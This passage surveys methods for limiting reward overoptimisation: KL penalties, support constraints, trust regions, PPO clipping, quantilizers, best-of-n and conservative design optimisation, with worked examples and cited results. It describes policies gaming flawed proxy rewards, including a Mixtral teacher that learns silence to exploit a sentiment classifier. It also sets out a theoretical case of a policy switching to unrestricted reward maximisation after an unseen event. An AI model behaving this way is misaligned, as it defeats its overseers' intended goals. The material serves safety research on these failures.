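One could instead require outputs to be typical, rejecting those that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. That would exclude the empty reply, but it could also exclude improvements. Yoshida and colleagues describe 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A typical story has ten errors, and only about 0.003% have none. (They print 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003.) The error-free stories are individually the most probable, so a strict typicality rule would forbid them.

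### Learned densities on unfamiliar inputs

The best-known evidence that learned densities can't be trusted away from the data comes from image models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested Glow, a model that computes the exact density of an image. Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but it gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than new CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers took 2.39 bits per dimension to encode and the new CIFAR-10 images took 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher density. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits. Two other kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 also gave the house numbers a higher density. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

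A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the house numbers had high density under the model but were not typical of its samples. A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away, where the log density is 1,536 nats lower. A model of clothing images gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one. Their test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. It caught several difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied a lot between models.

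Later work traced part of the problem to variety. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, studied the role of entropy, H, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If P is the training distribution, Q an unfamiliar one and p the model, the average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q equals

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

Even if the model is perfect, so that KL(P‖p) is zero, the unfamiliar data score higher than the training data whenever they are sufficiently less varied. For the coin, with Q always giving 100 heads, the terms are 67.3 − 0 + 0 − 69.3 = −2 nats, which corresponds to the factor of seven.

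Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found the same fault in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They attribute it to the difference between density and probability. If a model puts a billionth of its probability in a region a trillionth the size of the rest, the density there is a thousand times higher, but only about one sample in a billion lands there. Simple images can occupy such thin regions. They also cite evidence that Glow-like models respond mainly to local correlations between pixels, which would explain why house numbers in particular get high likelihoods.

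This fault does little harm if people only sample from the model. It matters much more for a support constraint, because an optimiser can search the whole permitted region, including the parts the model never samples.

### Modelling the reward's data separately

If the concern is errors in a reward model, the relevant support is that of the reward model's training data, which may differ from what the policy's starting model writes. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train one network both to score responses and to predict the next token in the reward data. If the policy picks a token that this network treats as unsupported, training gives that token the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their values as long as the policy stays in the support.

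The experiments used a large gold reward model and smaller proxies. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so some of the gap may come from the policy having learned to exploit the proxy. With the proposed method, the gold score kept rising at KL distances where runs with a KL penalty had already started to overoptimise. But the formal definition counts any token with positive probability as supported, and a softmax gives every token positive probability, so the method needs a cutoff to separate supported tokens from unsupported ones. It also does nothing about responses within the reward model's own data that the model scores too highly.

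Density estimators for robot actions make errors. In SPOT, the offline method that turns a density threshold into a penalty, Wu and colleagues use a model that gives only a lower bound on the density. If the bound is loose, a recorded action can look unsupported. Gao and colleagues, whose OSC method has a sharper cutoff, switched to a diffusion model and used its training loss as a rough substitute for the log density.

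Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded sample avoids estimating a density. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, store a numerical summary of every training image and measure how similar a new image is to its nearest match. They add more noise to less similar images, which lowers their likelihood, and then apply the usual likelihood test. This corrected the ranking on ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and scored only the noise, so the similarity measure accounted for most of its success.

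A rule that accepts outputs close to recorded ones is only as good as its measure of similarity. For example, "delete the backup" and "don't delete the backup" may have nearly identical summaries. A single bad record makes everything near it acceptable, and the rule may reject a good output that combines two recorded ideas because it is far from both.

### An imitator that can't rule things out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider a reference that is a learned imitation of a trusted person. Suppose the person never takes some action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches the person, and the policy copies the imitator. The KL from the person to the imitator is 0.01 nats, and the KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the policy to the person is infinite. Training the imitator makes the first KL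 small and the penalty makes the second small, but neither limits the third.

An ideal imitator would still give such actions some probability. Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator that averages the predictions of every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, weighting each by its simplicity and past accuracy. Any hypothesis that fits the demonstrations has a variant in which the demonstrator starts maximising the reward by any means after some event that has never happened. The two make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of data from before then can favour either. Their weights differ only because one is simpler, and each extra bit of program halves the weight. A variant that needs 20 more bits has about a millionth of the original's weight.

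A policy that follows the changed version after the event therefore has a KL of at most log 2²⁰, or 13.9 nats, from the imitator. This limit covers all the policy's later actions together, because once the policy has acted this way for a while, the imitator predicts that it will continue. In the formal theorem by Cohen and colleagues, the extra program has to describe the event, the reward and a number related to the target score, plus a short search procedure. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe KL limit extraordinarily slowly. As with catastrophic Goodhart, the theorem shows only that a bad policy exists within the limit, and an agent would still have to find it.

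They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. One copy of the model played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher earned more reward the more positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies, and it had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half a point. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the original Mixtral also assigned high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%.

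A policy within 10 nats of the reference can show a behaviour in every conversation only if the reference shows it in at least one in e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers fall silent that often, though they didn't count such conversations in the training data. If they are right, the policy was further from real conversations than from Mixtral. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, since Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian and silence would be a simple behaviour whatever the reward. But it does show that a KL budget for a whole conversation can allow a lasting change. When Cohen and colleagues made conversations longer without raising the budget, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

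### A cautious imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference. It keeps only the hypotheses that remain reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two hypotheses about a driver are left:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
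| Swerve | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Accelerate | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 40% |

The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do. If the true driver is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the driver does. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the driver, and the imitator gives zero probability to anything the driver would never do, which restores the support constraint that the softmax removes.

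The guarantee holds with high probability if the true demonstrator is one of the hypotheses considered at the start and the plausibility cutoff is low enough. A lower cutoff keeps more hypotheses, so the imitator queries the demonstrator more often. In the example, if the first hypothesis is true, a lower cutoff also prevents the imitator from swerving, which the driver sometimes does. Queries become rarer over time, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. This would allow, for example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t. The imitator would then make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and would never stop making them. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

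### A reference that is too confident

A learned reference can also make the opposite mistake and rule out nearly every action in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in robot control, where the reference is usually a bell curve over actions. A neural network fitted to expert demonstrations predicts the curve's mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0 in each situation. Training does not constrain σ0 away from the demonstrations, and in the paper's experiments it shrank towards zero there.

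If the policy is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its reverse KL from the reference is

log(σ0/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ0)²]/(2σ0²) − ½

Suppose that the policy's standard deviation σ is 0.1 and its mean differs from the reference's by 0.5. The KL is 1.6 nats when the reference's standard deviation σ0 is 0.5, 12.5 nats when σ0 is 0.1 and about 1,300 nats when σ0 is 0.01. When σ0 is this small, the penalty forces the policy to copy the reference's mean action even where that mean is only a guess. To confirm the cause, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's mean and varied only its spread. With smaller spreads, the penalty and the training gradients exploded and the robots performed worse.

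Setting a minimum spread wasn't enough, because the reference needs to be less certain in situations further from the data. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that compares each new situation with the recorded ones and is more uncertain the less similar they are. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they gave several references the same mean actions but different estimates of uncertainty. Policies trained with the Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 20% for those trained with ensembles and other neural-network estimates.

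This remedy relaxes the penalty in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen and colleagues want it to be strict. That was acceptable for the simulated hand because it practised as it learned and its reward correctly recorded whether the door had opened. An agent with a flawed reward, or one that can't safely experiment, would be free to act on its errors in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

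## What do trust regions and caps on the density ratio guarantee?

A trust region limits how far a policy can move in one training step. This helps keep training stable, but it doesn't keep the policy close to the original data, because each step starts where the last one ended. A cap on the density ratio relative to a fixed reference keeps the policy close and limits how much expected harm can grow. Whether the reference moves matters more than whether the limit is a hard constraint or a penalty.

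### A hard limit on KL

Replacing a KL penalty with a hard KL limit doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. With the t⁻³ reward, a limit of 0.003 nats still allows the average proxy reward to rise by about 150. The same construction can achieve any average proxy reward under any KL limit above zero, however small.

Better responses and extreme errors share such a budget, and Kwa and colleagues argue that training is likely to favour the errors. Once most of the average reward comes from errors, making them rarer would reduce it far more than making ordinary responses worse. They therefore think utility probably ends up near the reference's level, though they don't prove it.

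As shown earlier, a hard limit does help when it applies to a Rényi divergence of high enough order.

### Why trust regions exist

Researchers designed trust regions for a different problem, in which a learner collects data with its current policy, estimates which actions did better than average, and changes the policy to favour them. Those estimates describe the situations the current policy reaches. After a large change, the new policy may reach other situations, and its performance can collapse.

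Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on this risk. Let J(π) be a policy's expected total reward and L(π) an estimate of it that uses the situations the old policy visits. Then

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C max KL(π_old‖π), where C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)²

The maximum is over situations, A is the size of the largest advantage, and γ is the discount factor. The two sides are equal at the old policy, so any change that raises the right side must raise J by at least as much. Repeating the step gives a series of policies that never get worse.

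The constant C is too large for practical use. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, C is 39,600, so a step of 0.01 nats in every situation would incur a penalty of 396 but could raise L by at most about 14. The TRPO algorithm therefore replaces the penalty with a hard limit on KL. It limits the average KL over the situations visited, because a separate limit for each situation would be impractical. These changes give up the formal guarantee, but Schulman and colleagues found that rewards still tended to rise steadily on simulated robots and Atari games.

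TRPO limits the forward KL, but the direction matters little here because the proof requires only a small total variation distance, which a small KL in either direction ensures. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training language models on checkable answers, uses reverse KL and, like TRPO, measures it relative to the previous policy.

The theorem guarantees that the reward used in training never gets worse. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the guarantee does not extend to true utility.

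### How small steps add up

Suppose each step can make an action at most 1.2 times as likely as it was before that step. After fifty steps, an action's probability can reach about 9,100 (1.2⁵⁰) times its original value. An action that the original policy took once in 10,000 times could then make up 91% of the new policy's actions.

KL from the starting point can grow faster than the number of steps. For a bell curve of fixed width, it grows with the square of the distance the mean has moved. If fifty steps each shift the mean in the same direction and use 0.01 nats, the final KL from the starting point is 25 nats, although the per-step KLs sum to only 0.5.

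A penalty on the KL from the previous policy has the same weakness. With a penalty strength of λ, each exact step multiplies the policy by exp(U/λ) and rescales it. After k steps the result is

π0 exp(kU/λ)/Z

which is the best policy under a penalty of strength λ/k towards the original. The tie to the original therefore weakens as training continues. In the earlier example where wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones, setting λ to 10 gives a policy that is right 83% of the time after 16 steps, 50% after 32 and 0.4% after 50.

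### Clipping in PPO

PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, replaces TRPO's constraint with a simpler device. For each sampled action it maximises

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where r is the action's density ratio between the new and old policies, A is its advantage and ε is often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Once a good action's ratio passes 1.2, raising it further brings no gain, so that action stops contributing to the update. A bad action stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum keeps the action's contribution when its ratio has moved the wrong way, so that training can correct the mistake.

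Clipping removes the incentive to move the density ratio outside the clipping range, but doesn't keep it inside. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, although the range ended at 1.2. All actions share the same network, so an update that favours one action can push another's ratio further out of range. In a sample of a million actions, the condition for this held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that a policy can move arbitrarily far outside the range and never return, because nothing pulls it back.

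Keeping the sampled action's ratio within range wouldn't be enough either. With three possible actions, a policy could leave the sampled action's probability unchanged and move all of the second action's probability to the third. The forward KL from the old policy would then be infinite. Wang and colleagues proposed a version of PPO that checks the KL instead of the ratio and pushes the policy back when the KL gets too large, which improved the final results and the speed of learning.

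For language models, the clipping usually applies to each token separately. If every token in a 100-token response becomes 1.2 times more likely, the response becomes about 83 million times more likely in one step, even though every token stays within the clipping range. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) repeats the warning that PPO can't enforce a strict trust region and suggests adding a KL term to the objective.

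### Recent changes to the reference

Standard RLHF combines clipping with a KL penalty towards the original model. Some developers drop this penalty when a program can check the answers, and He et al. also cite methods that drop it while controlling response length. Without the penalty, only step-by-step measures such as clipping remain, and they don't bound the total change.

**A moving average.** Zhang and Ba replace the original model with an average of the policy's own past parameters. At each step, the average keeps a fraction η of its old value and takes the rest from the current policy. Their approximation of the training dynamics implies that, if the reward keeps pushing in one direction, the policy settles at a fraction

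(1 − η)/(1 − η + c)

of the speed it would have without a penalty. Here c is the product of the learning rate, the penalty's strength and the sensitivity of the model's outputs to that direction. With η = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the policy moves at half speed. A fixed reference corresponds to η = 1, which eventually brings it to a stop. A moving average only slows it down.

With this change and a new KL estimator, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. In the search-engine tasks described earlier, the two changes raised the score from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA and from 12.8% to 34.7% on Bamboogle. These figures don't separate the effect of the moving average from that of the estimator. The tasks also had reliable rewards, so the gains don't show whether the changes protect against reward errors.

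**A blend of both references.** He and colleagues give the KL from the original model a weight of m and the KL from the previous policy a weight of 1 − m. They prove that this is the same as a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two, proportional to

π0^m × π_prev^(1−m)

With a fixed reward and exact steps, the policy converges to π0 exp(U/(mβ))/Z. The blend therefore limits total drift, unlike a trust region alone, but only as much as an ordinary KL penalty of strength mβ does. At m = 0.1, the final penalty is a tenth as strong as a KL penalty of strength β.

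In the helpfulness tests described earlier, standard PPO beat the original model in 80.87% of comparisons. The blended penalty raised this to 88.40%, and adding clipping raised it to 90.37%. He and colleagues credit the method with reaching good responses that the original model rarely gives. A weaker ordinary penalty would also allow this, but the blend earned more reward than PPO at the same KL. Since an ordinary KL penalty already gives the best possible trade-off between reward and KL in theory, this suggests that the blend mainly makes training more effective.

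### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a cap on the density ratio relative to a fixed reference in 2015. A *quantilizer* ranks outcomes by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. With q = 0.01 and a reference based on human actions, it samples from the best-scoring 1% of what people would do, choosing each action in proportion to how often people would take it.

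No outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(x) is the harm from outcome x, and harm is never negative, then

E_π[h] = Σ π(x) h(x)

≤ Σ [π0(x)/q] h(x) = E₀[h]/q

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the reference. The proof assumes no knowledge of which outcomes are harmful and no particular relationship between the proxy and harm.

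Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the argument. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the outcome whose probability has risen by the largest factor, so a guarantee can depend only on the largest density ratio. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy reward for a given largest ratio because it gives the best-scoring outcomes that full ratio and gives the others zero probability. A policy that does anything outside the reference's support has no guarantee, so the cap includes a support constraint.

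Carey points out that methods that choose a single action by adding a bonus for closeness to the data can also cause unlimited harm. When actions are continuous, the reference gives any exact action zero probability, so a policy that always takes one action has an infinite density ratio. SPOT's penalty on the log density has this weakness.

### What the cap assumes and what it costs

The guarantee is useful only if the reference causes little harm. Suppose the proxy reward has a standard normal distribution under the reference, and the reference's expected harm is 0.01 in the same units. The table shows the worst case for several values of q.

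| q | Average proxy reward | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best setting is near q = 0.02, but finding it requires an estimate of the reference's expected harm. An engineer who could see only the proxy reward would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in designing AI agents, warns of this problem because lowering q seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If the reference is a learned imitation of a person who never takes a forbidden action, but the imitation takes it 1% of the time, the cap applies to the imitation's 1% rather than the person's rate of zero.

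The guarantee also depends on the assumption that harm is never negative, so an outcome may be worse than the proxy suggests but not better. Suppose half of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could choose only the harmful half. Carey proves that when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only copying the reference exactly has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either copying or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

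The cap also limits the probability of good outcomes that are rare under the reference. If the reference takes the better of two actions 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it only 10% of the time.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. With q = 0.1 at each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely. Choosing a whole plan at once would keep the factor at 10, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions under an assumption about the independence of costs, and gives an efficient algorithm.

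*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can settle in any state, when a small share of states display a false reward. The agent explores and then picks at random among the states with high displayed rewards. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, 1% of states are corrupted, and at least 10% of states display a reward of 0.9 or more. At most 10% of the states in that high-reward group are corrupted, so a random choice from it has an average true reward of at least 0.81. An agent that chose the state with the highest displayed reward could land on a corrupted state every time.

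Carey tested quantilizers by using a flawed proxy to rank human demonstrations and training a network to imitate the best of them. In a robot-hopping task, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimiser in all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only in hopping, where q = 0.01 did much better and larger values of q hardly helped. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a car-driving task and a pinball game. The harm guarantee applied only in pinball, where the top 1% of the 380 recorded games was only about four games. The networks also only approximate the filtered demonstrations, which weakens the cap.

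### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. It caps the density ratio at n, because a response must be among the n draws to be chosen, so expected harm is at most n times the reference's.

The KL is much smaller than this cap might suggest. Rank the reference's responses by reward and let u be the share that score below a given response. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u is −1/n. The KL is then

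log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats. It is exact when no two responses tie and an upper bound otherwise. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true KL can level off as n grows while the formula's value keeps rising. If a prompt has only two equally likely answers, the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

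*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives matching bounds for other divergences. For n = 100, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is at most 3.9 nats, but the bound on forward KL is 94 nats, because best-of-100 almost never returns a response from the lower half of the ranking. A quantilizer never returns those responses, so its forward KL is infinite.

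Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that best-of-n comes close to the best policy under a KL limit when rewards are bounded. The two behave very differently when the reward has a heavy tail. The next table compares the gain in average proxy reward for a standard normal reward and the t⁻³ reward.

| | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best-of-100 | Best policy within 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
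| Reverse KL | 4.6 nats | 3.6 nats | 3.6 nats |
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 100 | no limit |
| Gain, normal reward | 2.67 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| Gain, t⁻³ reward | 5.5 | 4.8 | no limit |

For a normally distributed reward, the cap reduces the gain only slightly. For the t⁻³ reward, it prevents the unbounded gains that a KL limit allows. With this tail, the gain from best-of-n still grows roughly as the cube root of n, so a very large n would again select mostly for error.

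### When best-of-n overoptimises

A cap on the density ratio doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Best-of-n eventually lowered utility in Kwa and colleagues' simulation with heavy-tailed errors, and Yano and colleagues showed that it can lower utility even when scores are normally distributed.

The earlier example, in which wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, allows a direct comparison with a KL penalty. For each n, the last column gives the result for a KL-penalised policy with the same KL divergence from the reference.

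| Draws | KL | Right answers, best-of-n | Right answers, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.8 nats | 87% | 83% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 86% | 78% |
| 11,000 | 8.3 nats | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 20% | 27% |

Best-of-n does better up to thousands of draws, because it gives less weight to the most extreme scores. With a million draws it does worse, because nearly every winner comes from the range where most answers are wrong.

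In practice, the number of draws that sampling requires provides some protection. Each extra nat of KL takes about 2.7 times as many draws, so reaching 10 nats, one of the targets Ziegler and colleagues used in training GPT-2, would take about 60,000 draws per response. A trained policy can reach the same KL and then produce each response in a single draw.

Aouad and colleagues show that the KL budget should grow like the log of the number of comparisons in the reward model's data, so ten times as many comparisons justify roughly ten times as many draws. This result assumes normally distributed rewards. If wrong answers have more extreme scores than correct ones, the best number of draws may be much smaller, and finding it requires checking whether some of the selected answers are correct.

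## Can closeness to real designs enforce requirements nobody wrote down?

Keeping an optimiser close to real designs can enforce an unwritten requirement if real designs almost never break it and the closeness constraint limits how much more common rare failures can become. A cap on the density ratio limits this well, but a KL limit does so badly. Neither helps much if real designs often break the requirement.

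Drug designers often score a molecule by docking, a simulation of how well it fits a target protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of generative models in drug design, describes how a program can exploit that score by attaching long, flexible carbon chains to a molecule. The chains raise the score by touching more of the protein, but they make the molecule worse at crossing cell membranes and harder to manufacture, two problems that the docking score doesn't measure. Chemists have already made the molecules in a drug database, so a designer might hope that new molecules close to them would be practical too.

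### How often an optimised design can break the requirement

Suppose that a design drawn from the reference breaks some unstated requirement with probability δ, and let p be the probability that an optimised design breaks it. To bound p under a KL limit of ε, sort all designs into those that meet the requirement and those that break it. Merging outcomes into groups never raises the KL, so

p log(p/δ) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − δ)] ≤ ε

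The terms p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) add up to at least −log 2, and the term containing 1 − δ is never negative. This leaves p log(1/δ) − log 2 ≤ ε, or

p ≤ (ε + log 2)/log(1/δ)

For chi-squared, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

p ≤ √(δ(1 + χ²))

If no design can become more than M times as likely as before, as with a quantilizer, then

p ≤ Mδ

Under a support constraint, the probability that the optimiser's chosen design breaks an unwritten requirement is zero if no design in the support breaks it. If even one does, the optimiser may choose that design every time, so the constraint doesn't limit the probability.

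The next table applies these bounds to a budget of 5 nats, measured as a Rényi divergence of three orders. This budget means that 1 + χ² is at most 148 at order 2, and that M is 148 at order infinity.

| Violation rate under the reference (δ) | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 39% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 41% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 27% | 0.04% | 0.000015% |

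If violations become a thousand times rarer in the data, the upper bound on the optimiser's violation rate falls a thousandfold under a density ratio cap, but only from 41% to 27% under a KL limit of 5 nats. That KL limit guarantees a violation rate below 1% only if the rate in the data, δ, is about 10⁻²²⁰ or less. With a density ratio cap of 148, a δ of one in 15,000 is low enough.

Some of this protection comes from allowing less optimisation, but the loss in score is again small for a normally distributed score. The best policy within 5 nats of KL raises the score by 3.16 standard deviations, compared with 2.80 for the best policy under a cap of 148.

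All these figures are worst cases. If designs that break the requirement score no better than others, optimising the score does not favour them, and p stays near δ. The bounds matter when breaking the requirement raises the score, as it does with the carbon chains in docking.

### What a clean record proves

Nobody knows δ for an unwritten requirement, but examples with no violations put an upper limit on it. If δ were three in a million, a million independent examples would all satisfy the requirement only 5% of the time. A million independent examples with no violations therefore show, with 95% confidence, that δ is below about three in a million. At that value, the three bounds for a budget of 5 nats become 45%, 2.1% and 0.04%.

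Recorded designs may also all meet a requirement for a reason the record doesn't show. Suppose one in five proposed bridge designs fails a stress test and an archive keeps only the designs that pass. Every archived design meets the requirement, but the archive has no failures to show where the boundary lies. A model trained on it may produce designs that resemble the archived ones but would fail the test. If the test also depended on the soil at each site, which the archive didn't record, even an exact copy of an archived bridge could fail somewhere else.

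The bounds use the violation rate of the distribution the optimiser is tied to, which is usually a trained model and not the data. *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering*, a review, warns that even the best protein language models, which learn from natural sequences of amino acids, often give high confidence to sequences that don't fold in experiments. *ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 70% to 80% of computationally designed proteins fail because they misfold or are unstable. If 70% of a reference model's own samples failed, a policy could fail every time with a density ratio of only 1.43. An engineer using the bounds should therefore test samples from the model as well as check its training data.

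### Early design methods

In *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) tied a search for brighter fluorescent proteins to a generative model of known sequences. A separate learned predictor estimated each protein's brightness. Their method, CbAS, aims for the reference's distribution conditional on reaching a target:

π(x) = π0(x) P(S|x)/P(S)

Here S is the event that the brightness reaches the target, P(S|x) is the predictor's probability of that event for design x, and P(S) is the average of P(S|x) under the reference. Since P(S|x) is at most 1, no design becomes more than 1/P(S) times as likely as it was under the reference. The exact distribution therefore satisfies a density ratio cap, and its designs break an unstated requirement at most δ/P(S) of the time. An ambitious target loosens the cap because it makes P(S) very small.

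Designs that reach such a target are also too rare to sample directly. CbAS therefore starts with an easier target and raises it step by step, fitting a new generative model to weighted samples each time. Designs get more weight if they are likely to reach the current target and if the new model produces them less often than the reference does.

Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS in a simulation whose ground truth was a statistical model fitted to real fluorescence measurements. They trained the predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data, so the search had to go well beyond the training data. Three methods with no reference found sequences that scored highly on the predictors but were dim under the ground truth. One of the three was close to CbAS without its reference, which makes it a useful control. CbAS reached the highest true brightness of the eight methods compared.

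Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed the score instead of restricting the designs. During training, a program repeatedly modifies recorded designs to raise their predicted score. Training then lowers the predictions for the modified designs and raises those for the recorded ones. The resulting score is pessimistic about the designs an optimiser would reach, and the method doesn't need a model of the data.

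They compared this method, COMs, with CbAS and with plain gradient ascent on a learned score. The next table gives results for four of their seven tasks. Each figure is the true score of the best of 128 designs, averaged over eight trials.

| Task | Best recorded design | CbAS | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 0.789 | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.927 | 0.977 |
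| Shape of a four-legged robot | 0.565 | 0.876 | 0.293 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 0.141 | 1.035 |

Tying designs to the data made a large difference on the robot's shape and none on fluorescence. It failed badly on the hopping robot, where a design is a list of 5,126 network weights and the dataset had only 3,200 examples. Trabucco and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of modelling all valid designs at once. COMs averaged 0.985 over the seven tasks on a normalised scale, against 0.750 for gradient ascent and 0.699 for CbAS.

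These scores don't measure how often each method broke a requirement, because each score is based only on the method's best design. A method could produce 127 useless designs and one excellent one and still score well.

*Diffusion Models as Constrained Samplers for Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Kong, Du and colleagues, 2024) addresses requirements, such as whether a chemist can make a molecule, that are hard to express as a formula but easy to illustrate with existing examples. The method fits a diffusion model to examples that meet the requirement and multiplies the model's density by an exponential function of the score being optimised. The resulting distribution has the same form as the best policy under a reverse KL penalty, so in theory the method becomes a support constraint as the score's weight grows. The method matched or beat earlier ones on six design benchmarks and a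 molecule task.

### Antibodies, drugs and proteins

The clearest laboratory evidence comes from antibodies. Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, trained a Gaussian process to predict how strongly variants of one antibody bind to their target. They then searched for better variants in two ways. One search maximised the predicted binding μ, and the other maximised

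ρμ(x) − σ(x)

where σ is the model's uncertainty, which grows with distance from the training data, and ρ sets how much risk to accept. Neither objective mentioned *expression*, which is whether cells actually produce the antibody.

The team made the top 48 designs from each search. Those from the unpenalised search expressed too poorly to measure their binding. Almost all of the penalised designs expressed well, and five bound more strongly than anything in the training data. Staying near known antibodies preserved good expression even though the score didn't include it.

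The experiment used one antibody, and its penalty was on uncertainty, not likelihood, so it doesn't show that a KL penalty would have worked as well. The same method also did less for fluorescent proteins in a computer test. The penalised search stayed within four mutations of the original protein, but the estimated brightness of the top 128 designs didn't differ significantly between the penalised and unpenalised searches.

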